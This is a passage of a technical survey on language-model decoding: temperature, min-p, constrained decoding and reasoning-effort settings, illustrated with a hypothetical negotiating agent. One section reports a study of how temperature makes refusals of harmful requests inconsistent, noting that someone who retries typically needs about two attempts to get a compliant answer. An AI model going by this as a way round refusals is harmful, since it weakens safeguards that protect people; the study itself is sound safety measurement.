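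On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. The same model solved 78.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Lowering the temperature alone thus gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained. Power sampling's lead over low temperature was larger for Phi-3.5-mini on a set of programming problems, where the three scores were 21.3%, 58.5% and 73.2%. A faster method, *Power-SMC* (2026), is designed to sample from the same distribution by reweighting partly written answers as it adds each token.

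Sharpening a distribution can lead to worse decisions. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight answers per problem from three models on three benchmarks and took a consensus, then weighted each answer as the power distribution with α = 4 would. The weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a four-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

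The A and B example shows how this happens. If A is the correct answer, with two derivations, and B is a wrong answer with one, A wins a majority vote under the base distribution. With α = 4, B's probability rises to 0.61 and B wins. In a representative case that Yang, Sun and Ma examined, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more, so the correct answer went from an average lead of 0.132 to a deficit of 0.072.

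### Accuracy

If the top token has a probability of 0.99, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 can change at most 1% of draws. This may explain why many experiments find no effect in that range. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open-weight models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with the vendor's recommended setting for eleven models and found no significant difference for any of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) varied the sampling settings in eight experiments. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of them, and repeated runs agreed on 98.2% of the answers, so few individual answers changed either.

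A small sample can make the effect of temperature look larger than it is. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested 156 answers per setting and reports accuracy of 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. It concludes that moderate temperatures are best, but the best and worst settings differ by only four correct answers, which could easily be chance.

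Temperatures above 1 are riskier because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose the top token has probability 0.99 and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. Their combined probability is 0.003% at temperature 0.7, 1% at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 1.3. A model that draws an unsuitable token every few words soon produces incoherent text.

La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models of up to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of professional knowledge, and observed this kind of breakdown in only some of them. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Among the audited Llama 3.1 8B outputs that reached the limit,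 all those at 1.3 were incoherent, and all those at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

Further training also affects how well a model withstands high temperatures. Hermes 3, which other developers trained from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19 points, while Llama lost 38. The exact losses are uncertain because each test had only 50 questions and the MMLU-Pro ones were all about business. But the collapse happened again when La Rosa used a different engine and higher numerical precision.

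Greedy decoding is prone to repetition. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to two bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, cut the share of outputs stuck in a loop from 28.8% to 18.0%, and shortened the average output by more than a quarter. An eight-billion-parameter model compressed the same way stayed at 16–17% accuracy under both settings, and nearly all of its outputs looped or hit the length limit.

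### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows, the model gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises the lower figure only to 38.2%, because it has to keep many unlikely words to reach its cumulative probability threshold. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%.

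Nguyen and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Min-p scored slightly below top-p at temperature 0.7 (35.2% against 36.1%), above it at 1.0 (30.9% against 27.7%) and far above it at 1.5 (18.4% against 0.7%). On GPQA, which contains graduate science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at temperature 3 while top-p scored 0.5%. GPQA has four options per question, so min-p's score was about the same as random guessing. The researchers also asked people to rate stories and concluded that min-p was better in both quality and diversity.

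Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings. The original analysis had left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Of 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling or top-p, five favoured min-p at the usual significance level, but only one did after correcting for the number of tests. At temperature 1, the stories scored 8.02 out of 10 for quality with min-p and 7.96 with plain sampling.

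Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large search on GSM8K that tested the same number of settings for each truncation method. Min-p did no better than the others with one prompt format, and it did better for only 2 of 12 models with another. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, ran a second human study with a new sampler implementation and kept their conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p led in the second study mainly at settings where all the methods scored worse than they did at other settings.

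Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers ask different questions. Nguyen and colleagues mostly compare methods at fixed temperatures, including very high ones, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best results each method can reach when its temperature is tuned too. La Rosa's findings are consistent with both. On the six models that kept their accuracy and went through the full comparison, no truncation method gained more than 3.3 points over plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, although the data can't rule out a gain of up to 9. On models whose accuracy collapsed at 1.3, every method helped, and the best one restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. The evidence supports using min-p to recover accuracy lost at high temperatures, but not to improve results at ordinary ones.

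### Diversity and refusals

Strong truncation can make temperature almost irrelevant. In the first human study by Nguyen and colleagues, readers rated how different three stories were from one another. The average rating was 7.0 out of 10 with a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. With a top-p of 0.1 it was 2.4, and it stayed between 1.8 and 2.4 as the temperature rose to 3. Their software truncated before applying temperature, so whenever the top token had a probability of at least 0.1, a top-p of 0.1 kept only that token and changing the temperature had no effect.

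More varied answers are not always more useful. Li, Zenn and colleagues sampled eight solutions per programming problem from a very small model (half a billion parameters). At least one solution was correct for 48.2% of the problems at temperature 0.6 but only 33.5% at temperature 1, even though this measure favors variety.

A higher temperature mainly makes refusals less consistent. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and otherwise complies. Over five attempts, there is a 41% chance that it will refuse at least once and comply at least once. At temperature 0.5, the odds of refusing rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance of mixed decisions falls to 6%.

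Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature affects the consistency of models' responses to harmful requests. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

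The 7.8% at temperature 0 can arise even though greedy decoding makes no random draws, because small numerical differences between runs can change which token ranks first. One of the models gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of the requests. For nine requests to the same model, out of 81 whose labels varied at temperature 0, the labelling model gave mixed labels to identical texts. The rise with temperature is therefore better established than the level at temperature 0.

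Most of the requests drew consistent answers. In Larsen's data, the least stable group was requests for copyrighted text, 89% of which had fewer than 16 of 20 answers in agreement. A low temperature makes behaviour more consistent but not necessarily safer, because a model that complies with a request 90% of the time at temperature 1 will almost always comply at temperature 0.5. Someone who can retry also needs only one compliant answer. Among model-request pairs with at least one, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two.

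### Models that choose their own settings

A setting can be fixed or variable. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) distinguishes methods that set one temperature for a whole response from those that adjust it at every token. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024), a small neural network attached to the language model chooses the temperature based on the context.

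*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) extends this to top-p with a system called AutoDeco. At each step, one small network takes the vector that summarises the context and outputs a temperature. A second network takes the same vector and that temperature and outputs a top-p value. The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Ordinary top-p has a sharp cutoff, which blocks the gradient that training needs, so the training version reduces token probabilities smoothly beyond the cutoff instead of setting them to zero.

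AutoDeco usually beat both greedy decoding and plain sampling at temperature 1. On four mathematics benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 42.5% with greedy decoding, 42.6% with plain sampling and 46.1% with AutoDeco. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain over plain sampling was only half a point. AutoDeco scored within a point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers had found by tuning on the test questions. Those settings differed widely between tasks. For the Llama model, they were temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9 on one mathematics test, but temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.6 on GPQA.

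AutoDeco uses small networks to compute the temperature from the context, so a specification of the sampler has to include those networks' weights instead of a single value such as 0.7. Wang, Ma and colleagues noticed that requests for more varied or more certain answers sometimes shifted the predicted settings in the requested direction. After extra training, an instruction to keep diversity low reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 and worked for 99 of 100 prompts. The control was imprecise, since a request for no randomness produced only a modest drop. The released models lack this extra training, but a counterpart's messages are still part of a negotiating agent's context and could in principle make the agent's choices more or less random.

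*Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* also allows the system to draw the temperature at random before it draws the token. The agent's distribution is then the average of its distributions at each temperature, weighted by how often each is drawn, which differs from the distribution at the average temperature. If the negotiating agent uses 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half, it refuses 10.7% of offers, compared with 13.2% at a constant 1.25. A reader therefore can't work out how often the agent refuses from the mean temperature alone.

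## Constrained decoding

Unlike truncation, constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a rule, however highly they rank. Agents need it mainly because other software has to read their output. Suppose the negotiating agent must answer with an action and a price in a JSON object (a common text format for data). If the model writes a sentence instead, the parser finds no valid action and the agent does nothing by default. A tool call fails in the same way if a bracket is missing or the tool's name is slightly wrong. Constrained decoding prevents these failures by giving every rule-breaking token a probability of zero, whereas an ordinary logit bias only makes such tokens less likely.

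### From a schema to a mask

The developer starts with a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the values each field may take. Engines such as XGrammar and Outlines compile the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for what may come next in each (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*). At every step, the engine looks up the current state and sets the logits of all tokens that can't come next to minus infinity. The softmax then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, the sampler draws one, and the machine moves to its next state. Formats with nested brackets also need a stack that records which brackets are still open.

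Constrained decoding is hard mainly because a model's tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) give a small example in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. Their language alternates two symbols, B and C. B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, and C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. The model's tokens are a, b, c, ab, ac and aba. At the start, the mask allows a, ab and aba, even though aba spans two symbols, a whole B and the first letter of a C. Once the model has written ab, the mask allows b, which lengthens the B, and a and ac, which begin a C. Park and colleagues precompute a table of which symbols each token can complete from each state, and their tool then needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per mask. They also found that some existing tools block tokens the grammar allows.

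Masking errors can reduce accuracy even when the output looks fine. An engine might allow only tokens that match a single symbol, which would exclude a token that combines a space with a quotation mark. The model then has to write the same JSON with an unusual sequence of tokens, which changes the context for everything that follows. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Accuracy was 41.5% without constraints, 30.8% with a mask that wrongly excluded such tokens and 41.8% with one that handled them correctly.

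### Two policies that both guarantee valid output

Even a perfect mask leaves a question about probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes the complete output x without a mask. An engineer who asks for valid outputs could mean either of two policies. The conditional distribution is what remains after drawing complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones. The masked distribution comes from removing invalid tokens at each step. For a valid output x, they are

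conditional: P(x) / P(valid)

masked: P(x) / (Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ)

The divisor P(valid) is the total probability of all valid outputs, so it is the same for every output. The divisor Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, so it depends on the tokens already generated, as the divisor for token-level temperature does.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with five-bit strings. The model picks each bit by a fair coin flip, so every string has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The conditional distribution therefore gives each of these 17 strings probability 1/17.

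With masking, both first bits are allowed, so the sampler picks 0 half of the time. After a first 0, only 0 is valid at each step, so the string 00000 has probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings has 1/32. The total variation distance between the masked and conditional distributions is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the conditional one is 0.75 nats, so an observer needs about six outputs on average to get 100-to-1 evidence that the sampler is masking.

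The same thing happens in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a programmer wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.4% to the function matrix_rank, which the installed version of the software library no longer has. Its replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, gets 19.2%, and matrix_power, which does something else, gets 0.2%. The mask allows "matrix" because matrix_power also starts that way. By the time the mask blocks "rank", the model can no longer produce linalg.matrix_rank, and matrix_power ends up with 57.7%.

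### When masking is exact

Let p(y) be the probability of token y at the current step. Let Φ(y) be the probability that the model, after adding y and continuing without a mask, will finish with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the conditional distribution gives an allowed token y the probability

p(y) Φ(y) / Σ p(u) Φ(u)

while masking gives it

p(y) / Σ p(u)

with both sums running over the allowed tokens. If Φ has the same value for all of them, it cancels and the two formulas agree. Conversely, if they agree, then Φ(y) equals Σ p(u)Φ(u) / Σ p(u) for every allowed y. That average does not depend on y, so Φ must be constant. Masking is therefore exact when, at every step the sampler can reach, each allowed token has the same probability of leading to a valid completion. In the five-bit example, Φ is 1/16 for a first bit of 0 and 1 for a first bit of 1.

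*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition and measures what happens when it fails. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the total variation distance between the two policies was between 0.17 and 0.68 for Qwen3-8B. On strings of balanced brackets it was 0.996. The model gave valid bracket strings a total probability of about one in ten million, so the mask restricted it to strings it would almost never have written otherwise.

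Masking can be a better policy than the conditional distribution. Suppose the negotiating agent's schema has only an action field, and the model chooses "refuse" 10% of the time. It closes the object correctly 95% of the time after "accept" or "counter", but only 50% of the time after "refuse", because it tends to add a reason, which the schema forbids. Masking leaves the refusal rate at 10%. The conditional distribution lowers it to 0.05/0.905, or 5.5%, because it discards every refusal that came with a reason. A developer who cares about the agent's decisions would probably prefer the mask in this case, though the conditional distribution is clearly better for matrix_power. Both policies produce only valid outputs, so knowing that an agent's outputs are always valid isn't enough to tell which policy it runs.

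### Repairs and their costs

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs until one is valid. It gives the conditional distribution exactly, but takes 1/P(valid) attempts on average, which can be very many. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the format, a 500-token output needs about 150 attempts. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, prompted an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for test files for the database SQLite, only 2 of 500 were valid. If an agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and does something else, it no longer follows the conditional distribution exactly.

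Grammar-aligned decoding uses failed attempts to adjust later sampling. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of its ASAp algorithm in which the sampler subtracts the probability of each failed text from the model's distribution and starts again. Subtracting invalid text doesn't change the odds between valid outputs, so the first valid output is an exact draw from the conditional distribution. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead treat ASAp as a sampler that keeps returning outputs while its estimates improve. This version matches the conditional distribution only in the limit, and getting close can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, its first 100 outputs were further from the conditional distribution than masked outputs were.

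Backtracking saves work by undoing only part of a failed output. AdapTrack lowers its estimate of Φ for a prefix whenever it finds blocked continuations, then decides at random whether to keep that prefix. In the five-bit example, a sampler that starts with 0 keeps it with probability 2/3 after seeing the options for the second bit, then with probabilities 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 after seeing those for the third, fourth and fifth. The product is 2/17, which lowers the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/17. The AdapTrack paper's proof covers the general case, relative to the prefixes explored so far. Melcer and colleagues use a backtracking rule that requires less computation but is only approximate. On a toy language with 4 valid strings out of 27, their method had a KL divergence from the conditional distribution of 0.05, compared with 0.18 for masking. It used 2.1 model evaluations per token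 of output, compared with 1.7 for masking and 3.6 for ASAp.

Markov chain methods start from a masked output and repeatedly propose a replacement. The version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues works like Karan and Du's algorithm for power sampling, except that each rewrite happens under the mask and the target is the conditional distribution. The simplest variant rewrites the whole output and accepts the new one with probability equal to the ratio of the new product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ to the old one, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Every intermediate output is valid, and the distribution approaches the conditional one as the chain runs but reaches it only in the limit.

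Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial outputs in parallel. It weights each by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. The result is approximate, but the error shrinks toward zero as the number of partial outputs grows. Importance sampling is a simpler, related method that weights only finished outputs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

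The five-bit example shows how far some of these methods get:

| Method | Conditional distribution? | Chance of 00000 | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | no | 0.500 | 1 output |
| Rejection sampling | exact | 0.059 | 1.9 attempts on average |
| Markov chain, 3 full rewrites | in the limit | 0.104 | 4 outputs |
| Importance sampling, 10 outputs | in the limit | 0.072 | 10 outputs |

Computing Φ directly would avoid all this. Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem. If the model picks letters uniformly, for example, computing Φ amounts to counting the valid strings. The computation is much easier when there are few valid outputs. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, they computed Φ exactly and removed the distortion, so an agent with a fixed menu of actions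 could do the same.

For larger grammars, Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate Φ from the parser's state. The correction is approximate, but on average it cut the KL divergence to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

Another approach is to retrain the language model to suit the grammar, as Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) do in *GrammarRL*. On two of three tasks, the retrained models matched or beat importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo methods that used ten times as much generation. But retraining changes the weights and rewards useful outputs, so it doesn't recover the original model's conditional distribution.

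### Accuracy

Experiments seem to conflict on whether constraints make models less accurate. Much of the conflict comes from combining a prompt that asks for a format, which alters the base distribution, with a mask, which alters the sampler.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions when they answered in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML. Adding a mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt. Writing a free answer first and reformatting it in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer closed models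 lost little or no accuracy from the prompt alone.

The mask can still severely hurt performance. One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on competition mathematics when a mask enforced XML, but only 3 with similar prompts and no mask. With the mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and format the same and found that masks helped or made no difference across eleven open models. They also proved that masking can't make a valid correct answer less likely, because the masked probability of a valid output x is its original probability P(x) divided by a product of numbers no greater than 1. The five-bit example is consistent with this, since strings that start with 1 stay at 1/32, although they should rise to 1/17.

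In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers they found in badly formatted outputs, so a mask could remove outputs that would have earned a point. The proof also assumes that the reasoning before the answer is fixed, but a mask that covers the reasoning can change it. Both results can be right, because masks help when software must parse the answer and may hurt when a person or a flexible program will read it.

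Constraints help most when they contain information about the answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues used a task where the model joins the last letters of several names, and required the answer to have exactly as many letters as there were names. Such rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Forcing the reasoning to start with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results and lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

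Constraints that exclude correct answers reduce correctness. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a mask that enforces the type rules of the programming language TypeScript but also blocks some valid code, such as calls to a function before it is defined. At temperature 0.1, the mask reduced the share of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs that passed all tests from 82.3% to 72.3%. When the mask blocked a valid program, the model often generated an unlikely continuation instead and ran out of time or tokens. In separate tests of syntax rules, constraints that allowed all valid code improved correctness by 2.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a two-billion-parameter model, while constraints that blocked some valid code reduced it by up to 97%.

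Small models have more to gain from writing freely first. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained output with the draft in its context. The draft makes valid tokens more likely before the mask applies, so the mask removes less. On school mathematics in strict JSON, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Format may matter less for stronger models. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, studies the question with causal inference, and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) describes a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

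### Does a format constraint affect only form?

Accuracy tests can't settle this for an agent. Each test question has a correct answer that the format is supposed to allow, but an agent's schema can leave out the action the model would have chosen.

Suppose the negotiating agent's schema lists "accept" and "counter" but not "refuse". For an ordinary offer, where the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to accept, 0.3 to counter and 0.1 to refuse, the mask changes them to 0.667, 0.333 and 0, as top-p 0.8 would. For the terrible offer, the model assigns 0.05 to accept, 0.25 to counter and 0.7 to refuse. Top-p 0.8 would keep refusal, but the schema removes it, which raises the probability of accepting from 5% to 17% even though every output is well-formed.

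The problem gets worse when actions share their first token. Suppose there is a fourth action, "renew", which extends an existing contract, and the tokenizer splits "refuse" and "renew" into "re" plus an ending. For another bad offer, the model gives refuse a probability of 0.7, counter 0.25, accept 0.049 and renew 0.001. A schema that lists every action except refuse must still allow "re", because "renew" starts with it. The mask then blocks "fuse", so the agent renews the contract 70% of the time. If it sampled from the model's distribution conditioned on the allowed actions, it would renew only 0.3% of the time. Giving each action a label with a distinct first token would prevent this, but the agent still could not refuse.

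Li, Zhang and Lv found a similar failure in a working agent. The agent could call tools to look up information, and a JSON schema specified the format of its final answer. With both features on, several open-weight models stopped calling tools and wrote valid JSON instead, even for tasks that required outside information. The same models called tools when the schema was off. The engine applied the schema's mask from the first token, and the marker that opens a tool call is not valid JSON, so the models could not start a tool call. The fix was to let the agent call tools without the mask and apply the schema only to the final answer.

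A format constraint can leave the relative probabilities of actions unchanged only if the prompt stays the same, the schema includes every action, the engine blocks no valid tokens, and each action is equally likely to lead to a valid output. Even then, the agent's behaviour can change, because the constraint removes malformed outputs, which also have consequences. If 10% of outputs are malformed and make the agent do nothing, and the rest split 60:30:10 between accept, counter and refuse, the agent accepts 54% of offers without a mask and 60% with one. A provider that commits to a policy therefore has to include the schema and the version of the engine that compiles it in the commitment, since two engines can produce different masks from the same schema.

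## Reasoning effort

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The sampler draws these reasoning tokens like any others, but users and counterparts usually don't see them. An effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, controls how much reasoning the model does. Some providers that no longer accept a temperature still let callers choose the effort, so for many agents it is the main setting a developer can change.

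### What an effort setting can be

Providers use the word "effort" for several mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a developer using these open-weight models selects one of three effort levels by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. OpenAI trained the models to write longer reasoning, on average, at higher levels.

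*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how other open-weight models implement reasoning effort. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number as its effort value, and its training penalised each token. Kimi K3's training penalised runs that went over a token budget, which covered tool-call arguments as well as reasoning. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained V4 to imitate them. Qwen3 can also have a hard budget, which the software enforces by interrupting the reasoning.

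A company that hosts other developers' models can add its own rule for reasoning effort. According to *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API*, DigitalOcean converts each effort level into a share of the request's output limit: 20% for low, 50% for medium, 80% for high and 95% for max. Low effort with a limit of 32,768 tokens therefore gives the same reasoning budget, about 6,554 tokens, as high effort with a limit of 8,192.

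Anthropic leaves more to the model, which judges for each request whether to reason and how much (*Steering thinking*). At low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at the two highest levels it always reasons. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it applies to the visible answer and tool calls as well as the reasoning. The software writes the effort value into the prompt, so changing the value means the prompt no longer matches earlier ones. In Anthropic's example, a second request reuses 3,546 stored tokens from the first, but a third request at a different effort level reuses none.

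Closed providers disclose only part of how reasoning effort works. *Steering thinking* mentions a system prompt that Anthropic adds whenever reasoning is active, but does not give its wording. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes effort as guidance on how much to think. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens and bills for them, but does not return their text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mechanism is proprietary and has no detailed public documentation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendor documentation, says developers can't predict precisely from Anthropic's effort levels when the model will reason.

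Level names don't mean the same thing on every model either. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data tasks, found that Kimi K3 maps "medium" to "high", while Gemini 3.8 Flash maps "extra-high" to "high". Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "medium" produces a different amount of reasoning on each.

### A sum over hidden reasoning

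Let x be the agent's context, e the effort setting, r a complete reasoning text and a the final action. The served policy is

π_e(a | x) = Σ p(r | x, e) · p(a | x, r, e)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. Effort appears in both factors. It changes how likely the model is to write a given r, and it can also change what the model does after writing it. If the effort value is part of the prompt, every later token depends on it, including the tokens of the answer.

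Suppose the negotiating agent reasons about an offer in one of two ways. It either glances at the price, after which it accepts with probability 0.8, counters with 0.15 and refuses with 0.05, or it works through the terms, after which the probabilities are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. For simplicity, effort changes only how often it takes each path:

| Effort | Glances at price | Works through terms | accept | counter | refuse |
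|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The total variation distance between low and high effort is 0.28. An observer would need about 25 decisions on average to get 100-to-1 evidence that the agent was running at high effort rather than low.

For a single token, the base distribution determines the distribution at every temperature. But an agent's behaviour at one effort level doesn't determine its behaviour at another. Imagine a second agent with the two paths reversed, so that a quick look makes it cautious and longer reasoning leads it to accept. At medium effort, both agents have the same probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At high effort, the second agent accepts 72% of offers, while the first accepts 48%.

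Log-probabilities don't help much here. If an interface returned the probability of "accept" after the agent had reasoned, it would be 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the reasoning path, not the served probability of 0.6, which is an average over all paths. There are far too many possible reasoning texts to compute that average directly, so one has to estimate it by running the agent many times at each effort level. Estimating a refusal rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes around 860 runs of the same decision.

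### Accuracy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance across effort levels instead of giving one score. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, including AIME (a mathematics competition) and Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks). The table combines some of their scores with others from *Argo-Bench* and the gpt-oss model card. The *Argo-Bench* figures are mean scores, and the rest are percentages.

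| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | – | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME 2026 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Terminal-Bench | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
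| GPT-6 Astra, *Argo-Bench* | – | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, *Argo-Bench* | – | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |

More reasoning effort usually helps, but the gains seem to come mainly on hard questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 69.2% of the hardest third of the questions correctly at high effort and 53.8% at low effort, with no such advantage on the easiest. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that the gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium, yet they also spent more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions probably cause both the longer answers and the errors, so comparing long and short answers within one effort level would wrongly suggest that more reasoning hurts.

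Claude Sonnet 5 did better with "none" than with "low" on both tests. For "none", Sun and colleagues turned off the model's separate reasoning, and they describe setting an effort value only for the other levels. If they sent no effort value with "none", the default of high effort still governed the visible text and tool calls, so the model may have reasoned in its visible text instead.

Small reversals, in which the score falls at a higher effort level, may be due to chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. But each task ran only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

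Even settings that should be identical can be hard to compare. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 150 requests to Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to high and 150 with no effort value, which Anthropic documents as equivalent because high is the model's default. Accuracy was similar, at 92.7% and 91.3%, but the requests that set effort to high cost about one cent more on average, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. This could be due to an undocumented difference or to chance. The requests covered only 30 problems, a few very long answers had a large effect on the averages, and the request that set effort to high went into the queue first in each pair. The median costs were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents.

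### Tool use and safety

Effort also affects how an agent carries out a task. Anthropic documents that at lower effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls and tends to act without explaining its plan. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high, and the cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

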